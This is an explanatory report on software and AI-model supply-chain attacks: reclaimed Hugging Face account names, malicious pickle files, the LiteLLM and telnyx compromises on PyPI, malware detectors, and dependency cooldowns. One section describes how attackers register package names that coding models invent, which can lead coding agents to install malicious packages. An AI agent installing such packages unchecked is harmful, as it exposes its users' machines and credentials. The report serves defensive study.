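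Someone probably inflated those numbers to make the repository look legitimate, so popularity is a poor test of identity. Checking a hash would not have helped either, since users got exactly the files the attacker had uploaded. Even a signature would have been valid if Open-OSS had signed its own files. Users needed to check that the account belonged to OpenAI, for instance by following a link from OpenAI's website.

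Checking the account name once may not be enough, because someone else can later take over the name. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of the account name and the model name, and many programs download models by that address alone. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organization deleted its account, anyone could register the name again. The new owner could then publish a different model at the same address, and programs that still used the address would download it.

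When an organization deletes its account, downloads of its models fail until someone registers the name again, which gives engineers a reason to investigate. If the organization moves its models to another account before deleting the old one, there may be no such warning. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working without being updated. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the programs start downloading the attacker's model.

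Unit 42 tested this on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy selected Hugging Face models in a few steps, and put a green check mark beside models Google had verified. The mark meant that the model could run on the service. It didn't guarantee that the account still had the same owner, and some marked models came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it, though that container had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

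The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers got the permissions of the machine running the model. They removed their code from the models after the tests. They also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that used addresses an attacker could take over. Someone could run one of these projects without knowing that it downloads anything from Hugging Face.

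After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared, and it blocks their deployment. This protects Vertex AI customers from names that stay abandoned long enough for a scan to find them. But if an attacker registers an abandoned name before then, the account exists again, and a scan that looks only for missing owners might not detect the change. Hugging Face could prevent the problem by never letting anyone register a previously used account name.

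Developers can protect themselves by pinning a model to a commit, which is one recorded state of its repository, identified by a hash. An attacker who registers the old name can copy the address but can't practically create a different model with the same commit hash, so the download should fail. Unit 42 also recommends that companies check important models and then keep their own copies. Either method protects against later replacement, but a company that pins or copies a malicious model will keep using it.

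Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for a model to recommend it again. In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models were recommending a package called "huggingface-cli". That is the name of a real command, but the package that provides it is called "huggingface_hub". Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The installation instructions for a research project from the Chinese company Alibaba included it.

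*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. Across all the models tested, 19.7% of recommended packages were invented. The average was 21.7% for open models and 5.2% for commercial ones, and the tests produced more than 205,000 different invented names. The models tested included some, such as CodeLlama, that are now several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

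As of July 2026, nobody had reported a real attack that used a package name invented by a language model. Such an attack is still possible, particularly when a coding agent installs packages without asking anyone. If an attacker has published a package under the invented name, an agent that checks only whether the package exists will accept it. The insurance company could avoid this by limiting its agents to packages that an engineer has already approved, though this would cause some delay whenever an agent needs a new one.

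### Signing models

Model files have had fewer of these protections than packages. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) argues that attackers can replace an open model with a malicious one, and that users often cannot tell how developers trained a model or what data they used. The paper proposes signing models with Sigstore and explores how developers could use it to prove facts about their training data.

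The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. A model often consists of many files, including weights, settings and scripts. The tool computes a hash of each file and signs a list of the hashes. The publisher can sign through Sigstore or with its own key. A user's computer can later recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed list. They will no longer match if someone has replaced part of the weights or edited a script.

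This would help against the takeover of an old name. Suppose the insurance company had recorded that a model's signature should come from a particular developer. An attacker who registered the developer's abandoned Hugging Face name could upload a new model there, but could not produce the developer's signature without also taking over the identity or key behind it. The check works only if the company compares the signer with the one it recorded, because the attacker can still produce a valid signature under another identity.

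A signature applies only to the files the developer signed. When someone fine-tunes or quantizes the model, the weights change and the original signature no longer matches. The person who made the new version can sign it, but users then have to decide whether to trust that person too. A signature also does not reveal a backdoor. If an attacker plants one during training and the developer does not notice, the developer will sign the compromised model.

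Some large publishers have started signing their models. Nvidia, which helped develop the OpenSSF tool, has signed the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025. Adoption elsewhere is harder to establish. Users also have to verify the signatures, and a count of signed models would not show whether they do. They may rarely do so, since Nguyen and colleagues found no such checks among the common ways of loading flagged models.

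## Catching a malicious package in the first hours

LiteLLM's October release passed most checks on its publisher, so somebody had to find the malicious code by inspecting the package. On PyPI, that inspection usually happens after publication. People can install a new version as soon as a maintainer uploads it, while security firms, users and PyPI's administrators are still working out whether it is safe.

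### From a report to a quarantine

Security firms and researchers run programs that scan new uploads for malicious code and report what they find to PyPI. Ordinary users can also report a package through a form on its PyPI page. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a separate channel for a group of security researchers, called Observers, whose software can send reports directly.

A PyPI administrator reviews each report and decides what to do. Until 2024 the main option was to delete the project, which is very hard to undo. PyPI then added quarantine, which hides a project from installers and stops its owner from changing it, but lets an administrator restore it later. Between August and December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and restored one. That project's owner had broken PyPI's rules by disguising the code, and fixed the problem when asked.

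PyPI designed quarantine to cover a whole project instead of a single version. That suits the typical malicious package, which has one version and no legitimate users. With an established package like LiteLLM, quarantine also blocks the clean versions, so a mistaken one could disrupt a lot of software that depends on the package.

PyPI had one full-time security employee when it introduced quarantine, and Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *PyPI exabyte year one person safety team* gives the same number for 2026. Volunteer administrators help, sometimes from their phones at night or on holidays. According to PyPI (2025), the team processed more than 2,000 malware reports that year, 66% within 4 hours and 92% within 24, and the slowest took four days. These times cover only the handling of reports, not the period before anyone noticed a problem.

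To cover nights and weekends, PyPI proposed quarantining a project automatically after enough credible reports. Under one possible rule, a quarantine would require reports from two Observers, or from one Observer and one ordinary user. Reports from ordinary users alone would not be enough, which would stop someone with fake accounts from taking down a legitimate package. PyPI had an automatic system by March 2026 but had not yet explained its exact rule.

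### The LiteLLM attack of March 24, 2026

The attacker got into LiteLLM's PyPI account with a token exposed through Trivy, a compromised security scanner, and uploaded two malicious versions. Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the part of LiteLLM that runs as a server. Version 1.82.8 also had a file that runs every time Python starts.

That extra file exposed the attack. It started a second Python process to steal credentials, but the second process also ran the file and started a third, and so on without end. FutureSearch, which makes AI research tools, describes in *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* how one of its engineers' laptops slowed to a crawl with 11,000 processes running.

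A code editor plugin that depended on LiteLLM fetched the latest release without the engineer choosing to install it. The engineer's own project allowed only older versions, but that limit did not apply to the plugin.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The first malicious version appears on PyPI |
| 10:52 | The attacker uploads version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | The editor plugin installs it on the engineer's laptop |
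| 11:09 | The engineer forces the laptop to restart |
| 11:40 | The engineer finds the malicious file with the help of an AI assistant |
| 11:58 | The engineer confirms that PyPI still offers the file, and emails PyPI |
| 12:04 | The engineer posts warnings on Reddit |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |

The AI assistant, Anthropic's Claude Code, at first wrongly blamed a runaway process, possibly one of its own, and ruled out malware. It found the file after the engineer kept asking it to investigate. Before accusing anyone, the engineer had it download a fresh copy from PyPI into an isolated container to confirm that the file came from there. The engineer credits such tools with letting developers without security training raise an alarm quickly.

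According to PyPI, the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which matches the engineer's email at 11:58. Quarantine took another 1 hour and 12 minutes, for a total of 2 hours and 32 minutes (the figures are rounded). PyPI received 13 reports from users and credits them with speeding up its response.

FutureSearch's first public warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), originally named only version 1.82.8. At 12:30, the company added 1.82.7, which lacked the file that crashed the laptop. By 13:03, someone using the LiteLLM owner's account had closed the public GitHub discussion of the attack, and hundreds of bots had flooded it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attacker very likely controlled the owner's account. If so, a warning sent only to that account could have gone to the attacker.

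Without the crash in March, the attack might well have been noticed later, but it is hard to say how much later. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that nobody would have noticed it if the malware had been better written, which probably goes too far. In October, a researcher at Upwind reported the next malicious LiteLLM release within 26 minutes, although security firms had more reason to watch the package by then.

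### How long it lasted and how many people installed it

Other accounts give a much shorter exposure window than PyPI, which counted more than 119,000 downloads over two and a half hours. LiteLLM put the window at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more convincing because the FutureSearch engineer's own record shows a successful download from PyPI 79 minutes after the first malicious version appeared.

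The download figures also give a rough estimate of the share of installs that automatically got the newest version. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute. During the attack, there were 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute, which is roughly 40% to 50% of the normal rate.

Nearly half of all installs took whatever version was newest. The estimate assumes that a Tuesday in March was an average day. If people install more packages on weekdays, the true share was lower. As with the October release, a download doesn't always mean an infected machine.

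Many of these people may not have known they were installing LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

At 780 downloads a minute, a delay in handling a report leads to many more downloads. If the rate was steady, about 56,000 of the downloads came after PyPI had received its first report.

### Telnyx, three days later

The attack on telnyx lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than the one on LiteLLM, even though the quarantine was automatic. More than half of that time passed after the first report. The public advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3* (2026), credits reporters from Google's open-source security team and the security firm Endor Labs.

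An automatic quarantine can still be slow because it waits until enough trusted people report the package. If PyPI was using a rule like the one it proposed in 2024, much of the delay may have been the wait for another report. An administrator might not have been faster, since by PyPI's timings the quarantine came at about 3:30 a.m. on the US East Coast.

Telnyx (2026) reports that the attacker published the malicious versions at 03:51 UTC and that PyPI had quarantined both by 10:13, more than six hours later. By PyPI's figure, the quarantine came at about 07:33. Both can be right if 10:13 is only the time by which Telnyx had confirmed the quarantine.

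### Missed attacks and false alarms

According to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025), PyPI tried scanning uploads itself in 2020 but stopped two years later because the scanner raised too many false alarms. Almost all uploads are harmless, so a scanner that wrongly flags even a small percentage of them creates a lot of work.

Montaruli and colleagues tested their own detector on 91,949 package versions uploaded to PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025. Of these, 216 were known to be malicious, or about one in 426. The detector counts suspicious features in the code, such as functions that run commands, disguised text, or code that collects information about a computer and then contacts the internet. A machine-learning model turns these counts into a score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

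Lowering the threshold catches more malicious packages but also flags more harmless ones.

| Share of harmless versions flagged | Malicious versions caught, out of 216 | False alarms in 37 days | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 2 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 21 |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 247 |
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 743 |

At the 0.1% setting, the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious versions a day and raised about two false alarms. In earlier interviews, PyPI's maintainers said they could spend about 20 minutes a week on reviews. Two false alarms a day would fit into that time if each took a minute to check. But the detector missed more than half of the malicious versions (124 of 216).

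Raising the setting from 1% to 10% catches only 16 more malicious versions and adds 8,371 false alarms, more than 500 for each extra catch. The detector probably missed more attacks than the table shows, because the 216 include only versions that somebody had identified as malicious.

A company can use a more sensitive setting because it has fewer packages to check. The researchers tried this with a large software company that used 584 Python packages, which had 1,596 new versions during the same 37 days. At the threshold for the 10% setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms, or just over one a day. None of the company's packages was attacked in that period, so the trial does not show whether the detector would have caught an attack. Still, the insurance company could use this setting for its chatbot, as long as it scanned each new version before installing it.

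Test results can also make detectors look better than they are. At a 1% false alarm rate, the researchers' model caught about 95% of the malicious packages in a standard research dataset but only 69% of those in an earlier set of real PyPI uploads. When they automatically rewrote the malicious code in the research dataset to disguise it, detection fell to 24%. Training the model on disguised examples raised detection to 87%.

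### Telling harmful code from useful code

Malicious packages often use the same functions as ordinary ones. A function that starts another program may be part of a normal build, or it may give an attacker control of the machine. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, using 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. It found that a detector's performance depends heavily on how it handles functions that have both harmless and malicious uses.

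| Detector | What leads to an alarm | Malicious versions caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Any use of a sensitive function | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| GENIE | Narrowly defined patterns, such as collecting several kinds of data and sending them out | 46.1% | 99.8% |
| GuardDog | Rules for suspicious patterns, including sensitive data reaching the network | 89.9% | 97.0% |
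| SocketAI | A language model's judgment of the code | 44.4% | 98.2% |
| IntelGuard | A language model's comparison of the code with known malware | 93.8% | 98.2% |

Nearly half of the packages in this test were malicious, so the figures in the last column would be much worse in a real registry. IntelGuard, the best detector overall, wrongly flagged 108 of the harmless packages, or about 1.5%. At the upload rate in Montaruli and colleagues' study, that would mean about 37 false alarms a day. The real number might be lower, because popular packages tend to set off more false alarms.

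SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the large gap between them comes from how they used it. SocketAI prompts the model to challenge its own malware warnings, and the model often withdrew correct ones. IntelGuard first finds similar known malware and gives it to the model for comparison. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from a published description and note that the commercial service may work better.

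Language models are also slower. SocketAI took 146 seconds per package, while GuardDog took less than 3. The researchers suggest scanning every package with a fast tool and using a language model only on the packages the fast tool flags. This saves money, but the language model won't scan any malicious packages the fast tool misses.

Cost may soon stop being the main obstacle to scanning every new release. The AI agents in *CHASE* caught 98.4% of 500 malicious packages and wrongly flagged 0.08% of 2,500 harmless ones. They took a median of 4.5 minutes per package on a server with one graphics processor. PyPI received about 2,500 new versions a day in Montaruli and colleagues' sample, so roughly eight such servers could check them all.

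However, to save time, CHASE reads only the installation script and the file that runs when a program loads the package, plus any Python files the second one imports. It would not have read the file that crashed the FutureSearch engineer's laptop. A tool that reads only code would also miss the attack in 21% of the malicious npm versions, which had no malicious JavaScript, only a command in the package's installation settings.

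A detector's score on one registry may be a poor predictor of its score on another. GuardDog caught about 90% of the malicious npm versions but less than 7% of the malicious Python packages in Montaruli and colleagues' test, which allowed fewer false alarms.

### How detectors age

Detectors also get worse as attackers change their methods. One of the machine-learning detectors in the npm comparison caught 87% of the malicious versions from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to malware becoming simpler and looking more like ordinary code. The average malicious package made about 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023, so the detector had less evidence to use.

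*MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline on PyPI. The researchers trained several detectors on malicious packages from 2021 and 2022 and tested them on newer ones. One detector caught 80% of malicious packages from the training years, 59% from 2023 and 53% from 2024. They conclude that detectors need regular retraining on new malware.

Someone has to find new malware before a detector can be retrained on it, and may have to do so with an outdated detector. Guo and colleagues attribute GuardDog's recovery after a decline in the npm comparison to updates to its rules. IntelGuard caught more than 91% of malicious packages in every period from 2021 onward. This is encouraging for detectors that compare new code with known attacks, but it does not show how well they would handle an attack unlike any in their records.

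### Packages that few people watch

LiteLLM had millions of installs a week, so a fault in the malware soon crashed the computer of someone willing to investigate. An obscure package has fewer users to notice a problem. The package that stole Amazon cloud credentials took more than three and a half years to reach 37,100 downloads. At the average rate during the March attack, the malicious LiteLLM versions reached that number in about 47 minutes.

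So even when people notice an attack on a popular package quickly, it can reach far more victims before anyone stops it.

Automatic scanning could help most with obscure packages, because it doesn't depend on users noticing anything. Gao and colleagues scanned 64,348 new PyPI uploads over about five weeks and found 113 previously unidentified malicious packages. PyPI removed 109 of them. Since 2025 PyPI has also automatically flagged new projects whose names appear to imitate existing ones. But if a scanner checks only new packages, it may not recheck malware that gets past it, even after the scanner improves.

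### Closing old releases to new files

A single release on PyPI can contain several files, such as builds for different versions of Python. Until July 2026, maintainers could add files to a release no matter how old it was. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version that people had used safely for years. A company that had pinned only the version number might then have installed the new file, although a lockfile with hashes would have prevented this.

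PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes a rule that prevents anyone from adding files to a release more than 14 days old. PyPI staff had discussed the idea since January 2024 and returned to it after the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks. They knew of no attacker who had added malicious files to an old release, and thought this was probably because attackers had not realized it was possible.

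The delay was partly due to maintainers who added files to old releases for legitimate reasons, usually to support a new version of Python. A discussion on the Python forum, *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, reports that since the start of 2025, 1,295 projects had added files to a release at least 14 days after it came out. But only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added support for Python 3.14 that late. Those projects can publish a new version instead.

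An attacker can still add a file during the first 14 days. After that, they have to publish a new version, which scanners and users are more likely to notice.

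## Waiting before installing and relying on others to look first

In March, PyPI took two and a half hours to block the malicious LiteLLM versions, too long to protect anyone whose software fetched the newest release automatically. A company can avoid being among the first to install a release by pinning its packages, so that its software doesn't install new versions automatically. It can also set a cooldown, so that engineers who request an update only get versions that have been public for some days.

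Many companies still install new releases almost immediately. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organizations studied had used at least one package within a day of its release.

### Pinning and cooldowns

A project can accept any version of a package within a range, or only one exact version. A range lets fixes install automatically, but it also accepts code that hasn't been written yet. Pinning an exact version avoids this, and the safest way to pin is with a lockfile that includes hashes. Python's "pip freeze" command records versions without hashes, so PyPI doesn't count its output as a lockfile. LiteLLM says people running its official Docker image avoided the attack in March because the image pins its packages.

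Engineers have to update their pinned versions eventually, or they miss fixes. The installer normally picks the newest versions, so it could pin a malicious one if they update at the wrong moment. A cooldown helps by making the installer ignore versions that reached the registry too recently.

| Tool | What it does | Cooldown | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip | Installs Python packages | Any number of days, since version 26.1 (April 2026) | No |
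| uv | Installs Python packages | Any period, since December 2025, with exceptions for chosen packages | No |
| npm | Installs JavaScript packages | Any number of days, since February 2026, with a later option to exempt packages | No |
| Dependabot | Proposes updates to projects on GitHub | Three days, adjustable | Yes, since July 2026 |

The programmer Simon Willison tried pip's option for waiting before installing new releases in April, three days after he released version 0.31 of a package called LLM. He set pip to install only releases at least four days old, and it installed version 0.30.

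A cooldown set for one project doesn't protect the rest of the computer, just as the FutureSearch engineer's version limit didn't cover the editor plugin in March. PyPI therefore recommends setting a cooldown for the whole machine. Dependabot's default cooldown, announced in GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), delays only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so an engineer who types an install command can still get a version released ten minutes earlier.

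The tool also needs a reliable publication date. PyPI records the upload time of each file. For GitHub Actions, the reusable steps in many release pipelines, Dependabot uses the date of the underlying code change instead. *Package managers need to cool down* points out that a version prepared 100 days ago but released yesterday would pass a seven-day cooldown.

### A short attack and a long one

If the insurance company had set a three-day cooldown before the March attack, its installer would have skipped the first malicious version of LiteLLM until 10:39 UTC on March 27, three days after its release. PyPI quarantined that version at about 13:11 on March 24, more than 69 hours before the company could have installed it. The cooldown would have protected the company even if no one there knew about the attack.

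Suppose an attacker hides the malicious code well enough that nobody finds it for 30 days. The company installs it on day three and runs it for 27 days. The cooldown has shortened the exposure by a tenth, which is little help if the malware steals passwords on the first day it runs. Even the 21-day wait that the security company Snyk uses for its automatic upgrades would be too short.

In 2024, a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most Linux systems, went unnoticed for about five weeks.

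Still, most known attacks on popular packages are short. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks from 2018 to 2026 and concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of them. Datadog calculates that a 12-hour cooldown would have been enough to avoid the large npm attacks on axios and in the s1ngularity campaign.

GitHub warns that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system, but the last claim is too broad. A three-day cooldown would have blocked LiteLLM's October release, which came from a compromised build system, because PyPI removed it in under two hours. @IT reports that GMO Flatt Security, which holds back new PyPI packages for three days for its customers, said none of them suffered harm.

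If cooldowns become common, attackers may write malware that stays inactive for the first week. Datadog expects patient attackers to try this. They would have to give up stealing credentials immediately, and scanners would have more time to examine the code.

### Holding new releases at the registry

A company with a cooldown benefits when someone else installs a bad release first and reports it. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (Paterson, 2026), the programmer Cal Paterson argues that this turns people who haven't configured a cooldown into unpaid testers without their agreement. Paterson also thinks it is wasteful for every package installer to build the feature and every project to set it up.

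Paterson's alternative is an upload queue. A maintainer would send a new version to the registry as usual, but the registry would wait a few days before offering it to the public. Meanwhile, security firms could scan it, anyone could see what had changed, and volunteers could try it. The registry would also notify the maintainers of the pending release.

That notice could have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM. The malicious release came out while the staff in California were asleep, but with a three-day queue they could have seen the notice in the morning and cancelled the release. In March the attacker probably controlled the owner's account, so a notice would have had to reach someone else too.

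Debian, a widely used version of Linux, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" edition. A Ruby package server called gem.coop lets users choose a 48-hour delay. Paterson suggests registries could pay for a queue partly by charging companies for faster review.

Woodruff, whose November 2025 post popularized cooldowns, replied in carlana's Lobste.rs forum thread about the essay. Woodruff accepts that cooldowns are a form of free-riding, but says security firms do the work and have a financial reason to find malware quickly. The firms scan new releases whether or not anyone has installed them.

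Woodruff agrees that a queue is the more correct solution, but thinks it would be much harder to introduce. People have legitimate reasons to skip the queue, and a registry would have to decide whom to let through. Debian accepts packages from a limited group of trusted people, while anyone can publish on PyPI, which has one full-time security employee. Paterson answered that most of the work would be in switching to a queue, and that if scanners can find malware without anyone being harmed, there is no reason to let it harm people while they scan. This is the best argument for a queue, and Woodruff's reply about security firms strengthens it. But *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reported that registries such as PyPI had announced no plans for a queue.

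### Who found the attacks

Woodruff cited the March attack on LiteLLM as one that scanners had found, but the public record suggests that a victim found it. The official advisory, which Schaumann (2026) sent to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, credits Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch. Other cases fit Woodruff's argument better.

| Attack | Who raised the first known alarm | Victim or researcher? |
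|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 | An engineer who noticed slow logins | A user of the software |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | An engineer whose laptop crashed | Victim |
| telnyx, March 2026 | Google's open-source security team and Endor Labs | Researchers |
| mistralai and more than 170 npm packages, May 2026 | Aikido Security | Researchers |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A researcher at Upwind | Researcher |

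Five cases are too few for a reliable proportion, and it isn't always clear from the accounts whether a researcher's first clue came from a scanner or a customer. But the cases show that researchers often find attacks without waiting for a victim to complain.

A scanner may have caught the March attack as well. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says that the company's software detected and blocked both malicious versions within seconds. Sonatype is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible because automatic scanners can examine a release as soon as it appears. According to PyPI, the first report came 79 minutes after the upload. If Sonatype's account is right, its customers were safe while everyone else could still download the malware. A cooldown helps everyone else only if someone reports the malware to the registry and the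 registry acts before the wait is over.

### What happens if everyone waits

An example with invented numbers shows why companies might leave checking to others. Suppose 1,000 companies use a package, and each new release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. An attack would cost each company $100,000, so using an unchecked release costs each one $100 on average. Checking costs $20 and always reveals an attack, and a company that finds one warns the others in time to avoid it.

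A company on its own would check, because spending $20 would save it $100. With others around, its check matters only if nobody else does one. If there is an 80% chance that someone else will check, the company's own check saves an average of 20% of $100, or $20, which is what it costs. Above 80%, the company does better by waiting.

If all the companies reason this way and decide independently, they settle where each would do equally well by checking or waiting. Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma.

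| Companies | Chance that a given company checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 20% |

Having more users doesn't make the package safer, because each has less reason to check. With 1,000 companies, one release in five goes unchecked, although a single $20 check would save the group an average of $100,000. A cooldown can't fix this, because if nobody looks during the three days, all the companies install the malicious version on the fourth day.

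Security firms change the result because they earn money from finding malware, through sales and publicity, even when everyone else waits. But they don't find everything. Suppose they catch 90 of every 100 malicious releases within three days, and another five are discovered only because they harm people who install immediately. Companies that wait then face the remaining five. If everyone waits, nobody is harmed early enough to expose the second group, so ten attacks reach everyone.

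The companies that were already waiting go from five attacks to ten, while people who used to install immediately go from 100 to ten. A three-day queue at the registry would have the same effect without anyone having to configure it.

In this example, cautious companies do gain from other people's misfortune, as Paterson says, but Woodruff is right that most of their protection comes from scanners. In practice, the balance between the two depends on how much scanners catch, and nobody has a good figure for all scanners combined.

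People who install immediately may also benefit when others wait. One participant in carlana's thread pointed out that an attack that reaches fewer machines in its first hours is less profitable, so attackers have less reason to try it.

quad's thread, *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, is about another option. In a phased rollout, a new release goes to a small share of users first and to the rest later. This could spread the risk more fairly, but the first group would still receive any malware that scanners had missed.

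### Security fixes that can't wait

Waiting also delays fixes for ordinary security flaws. Once a maintainer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. LiteLLM warns that AI agents speed this up, and plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them.

The danger of a three-day delay depends on the flaw. A reader's comment on Brockmeier's article gives the example of attackers who can probe only 1% of vulnerable sites a day. Waiting three days would then mean roughly a 3% chance of an attack. If a flaw lets malware spread on its own between machines, three days could be far too long.

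The usual solution is to exempt security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, propose them immediately. With pip, an engineer can set the cooldown to zero days for a single installation, but must first know the fix exists. PyPI therefore recommends combining cooldowns with a scanner that checks installed packages for known flaws. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the cooldown automatically when someone has published a security warning about the version in use.

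These exemptions don't help if a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it. They also give attackers a way around the wait if they can pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix. An upload queue would have the same weakness. The registry would decide once for everybody, which would save users a lot of work but expose all of them if it made a mistake.

### Did fewer people take the newest version in October?

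Comparing malicious downloads in the two LiteLLM attacks with the normal install rate gives a rough idea of whether people had become more careful.

| | March 24, 2026 | October 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious downloads from PyPI | 119,000 | 49,000 |
| Time available | 152 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Normal installs per minute | About 1,700 | About 2,280 |
| Share that took the malicious version | About 46% | About 21% |

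The share appears to have fallen by more than half, but the figures come from different sources. The March numbers come from PyPI. The October downloads and times come from Wiz, which used ClickPy, a public statistics service, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. The normal October rate is based on Socket's estimate of 23 million downloads a week, which Help Net Security reported. If these sources count downloads by mirrors differently, some of the drop may not be real.

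These shares depend heavily on the normal download rate. Trend Micro puts LiteLLM downloads at 3.4 million for a single day around the March attack, well above PyPI's weekly average. Using that figure lowers the March share to 33%. The October share would also be lower if that day was busier than average.

A real fall would make sense. Between the two attacks, pip gained a practical cooldown setting and Dependabot began waiting by default, and the March attack gave LiteLLM's users a strong reason to pin it. The download counts can't separate these causes or show how many people avoided the October release on purpose.

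## Scanning model files and agent skills for malicious code

Outside firms do most of the scanning on PyPI, but Hugging Face itself scans every file whenever a publisher changes a repository. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says a result can take up to a few minutes. Deciding whether the code in a model file is malicious is harder, since many harmless models also run code when they load.

### How a model file can run code

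A pickle file contains instructions that Python runs when it reads the file. Most are routine, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that some load a function by name from software already on the computer, and others call that function with values stored in the file.

An ordinary model file uses these instructions to call functions that rebuild its tables of weights. An attacker can use them to call a function that runs commands on the computer.

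A safetensors file contains a short index, which gives the name, size and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. A program loading the file copies the weights into memory and has no code to run. Hugging Face created the format for this reason, and in April 2026 it handed the project to the foundation behind PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

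*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 model file formats and found that five, all pickle or close relatives of it, let an attacker run code freely. Four formats used with the TensorFlow and Keras toolkits allowed it in some circumstances. The researchers knew of no way to do it with the other six, which include safetensors.

Pickle is still common in new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month each. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The most popular of these files, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

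Safetensors also doesn't secure the other files in the same repository. Some models need custom code, which the developer supplies as Python scripts beside the weights. The standard library for loading Hugging Face models runs these scripts only if the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code", but it then runs them whatever format the weights are in.

An attacker may not need that option. The fake OpenAI release of May 2026 came with instructions to run a script that installed password-stealing malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. Datasets can also come with scripts, and Zhao and colleagues found nine malicious scripts among about 176,000 datasets.

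### Lists of safe and dangerous functions

Most pickle scanners read a file without running it, note which functions it would import, and compare them with a list. A denylist scanner, such as ModelScan, raises an alarm when it finds a function on its list of dangerous ones, so it misses any dangerous function missing from the list. Karlo Zanki, the ReversingLabs researcher who examined the malicious models reported in January 2025, argues in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* that such lists can't keep up as threats change.

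An allowlist scanner, such as Fickling from the security firm Trail of Bits, flags any function that is not on its list of safe ones. It is less likely to miss an unfamiliar attack than a scanner that uses a blocklist of known dangerous functions, but it also flags harmless models that use a function not on the list. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines an allowlist and a blocklist.

A restricted loader blocks any function that isn't on an allowlist while a model loads. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6. A company that uses one doesn't need anyone to read alerts, but some harmless models won't load. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which a restricted loader called PickleBall failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. Of those 51, 36 were YOLO models, a popular family for recognizing objects in images. An engineer whose model won't load may turn the protection off.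 Nguyen and colleagues found many programs that loaded flagged models with an available safeguard missing or disabled.

All these tools judge a function mainly by its name, which is often not enough to tell whether it is being used maliciously. Many YOLO models use a built-in Python function that looks up part of an object. An attacker can use the same function to reach something dangerous, so scanners tend to flag it.

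The labels on Hugging Face show the result. Of the 9,544 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample, 8,859 had a valid scan result.

| Hugging Face label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 66% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 34% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

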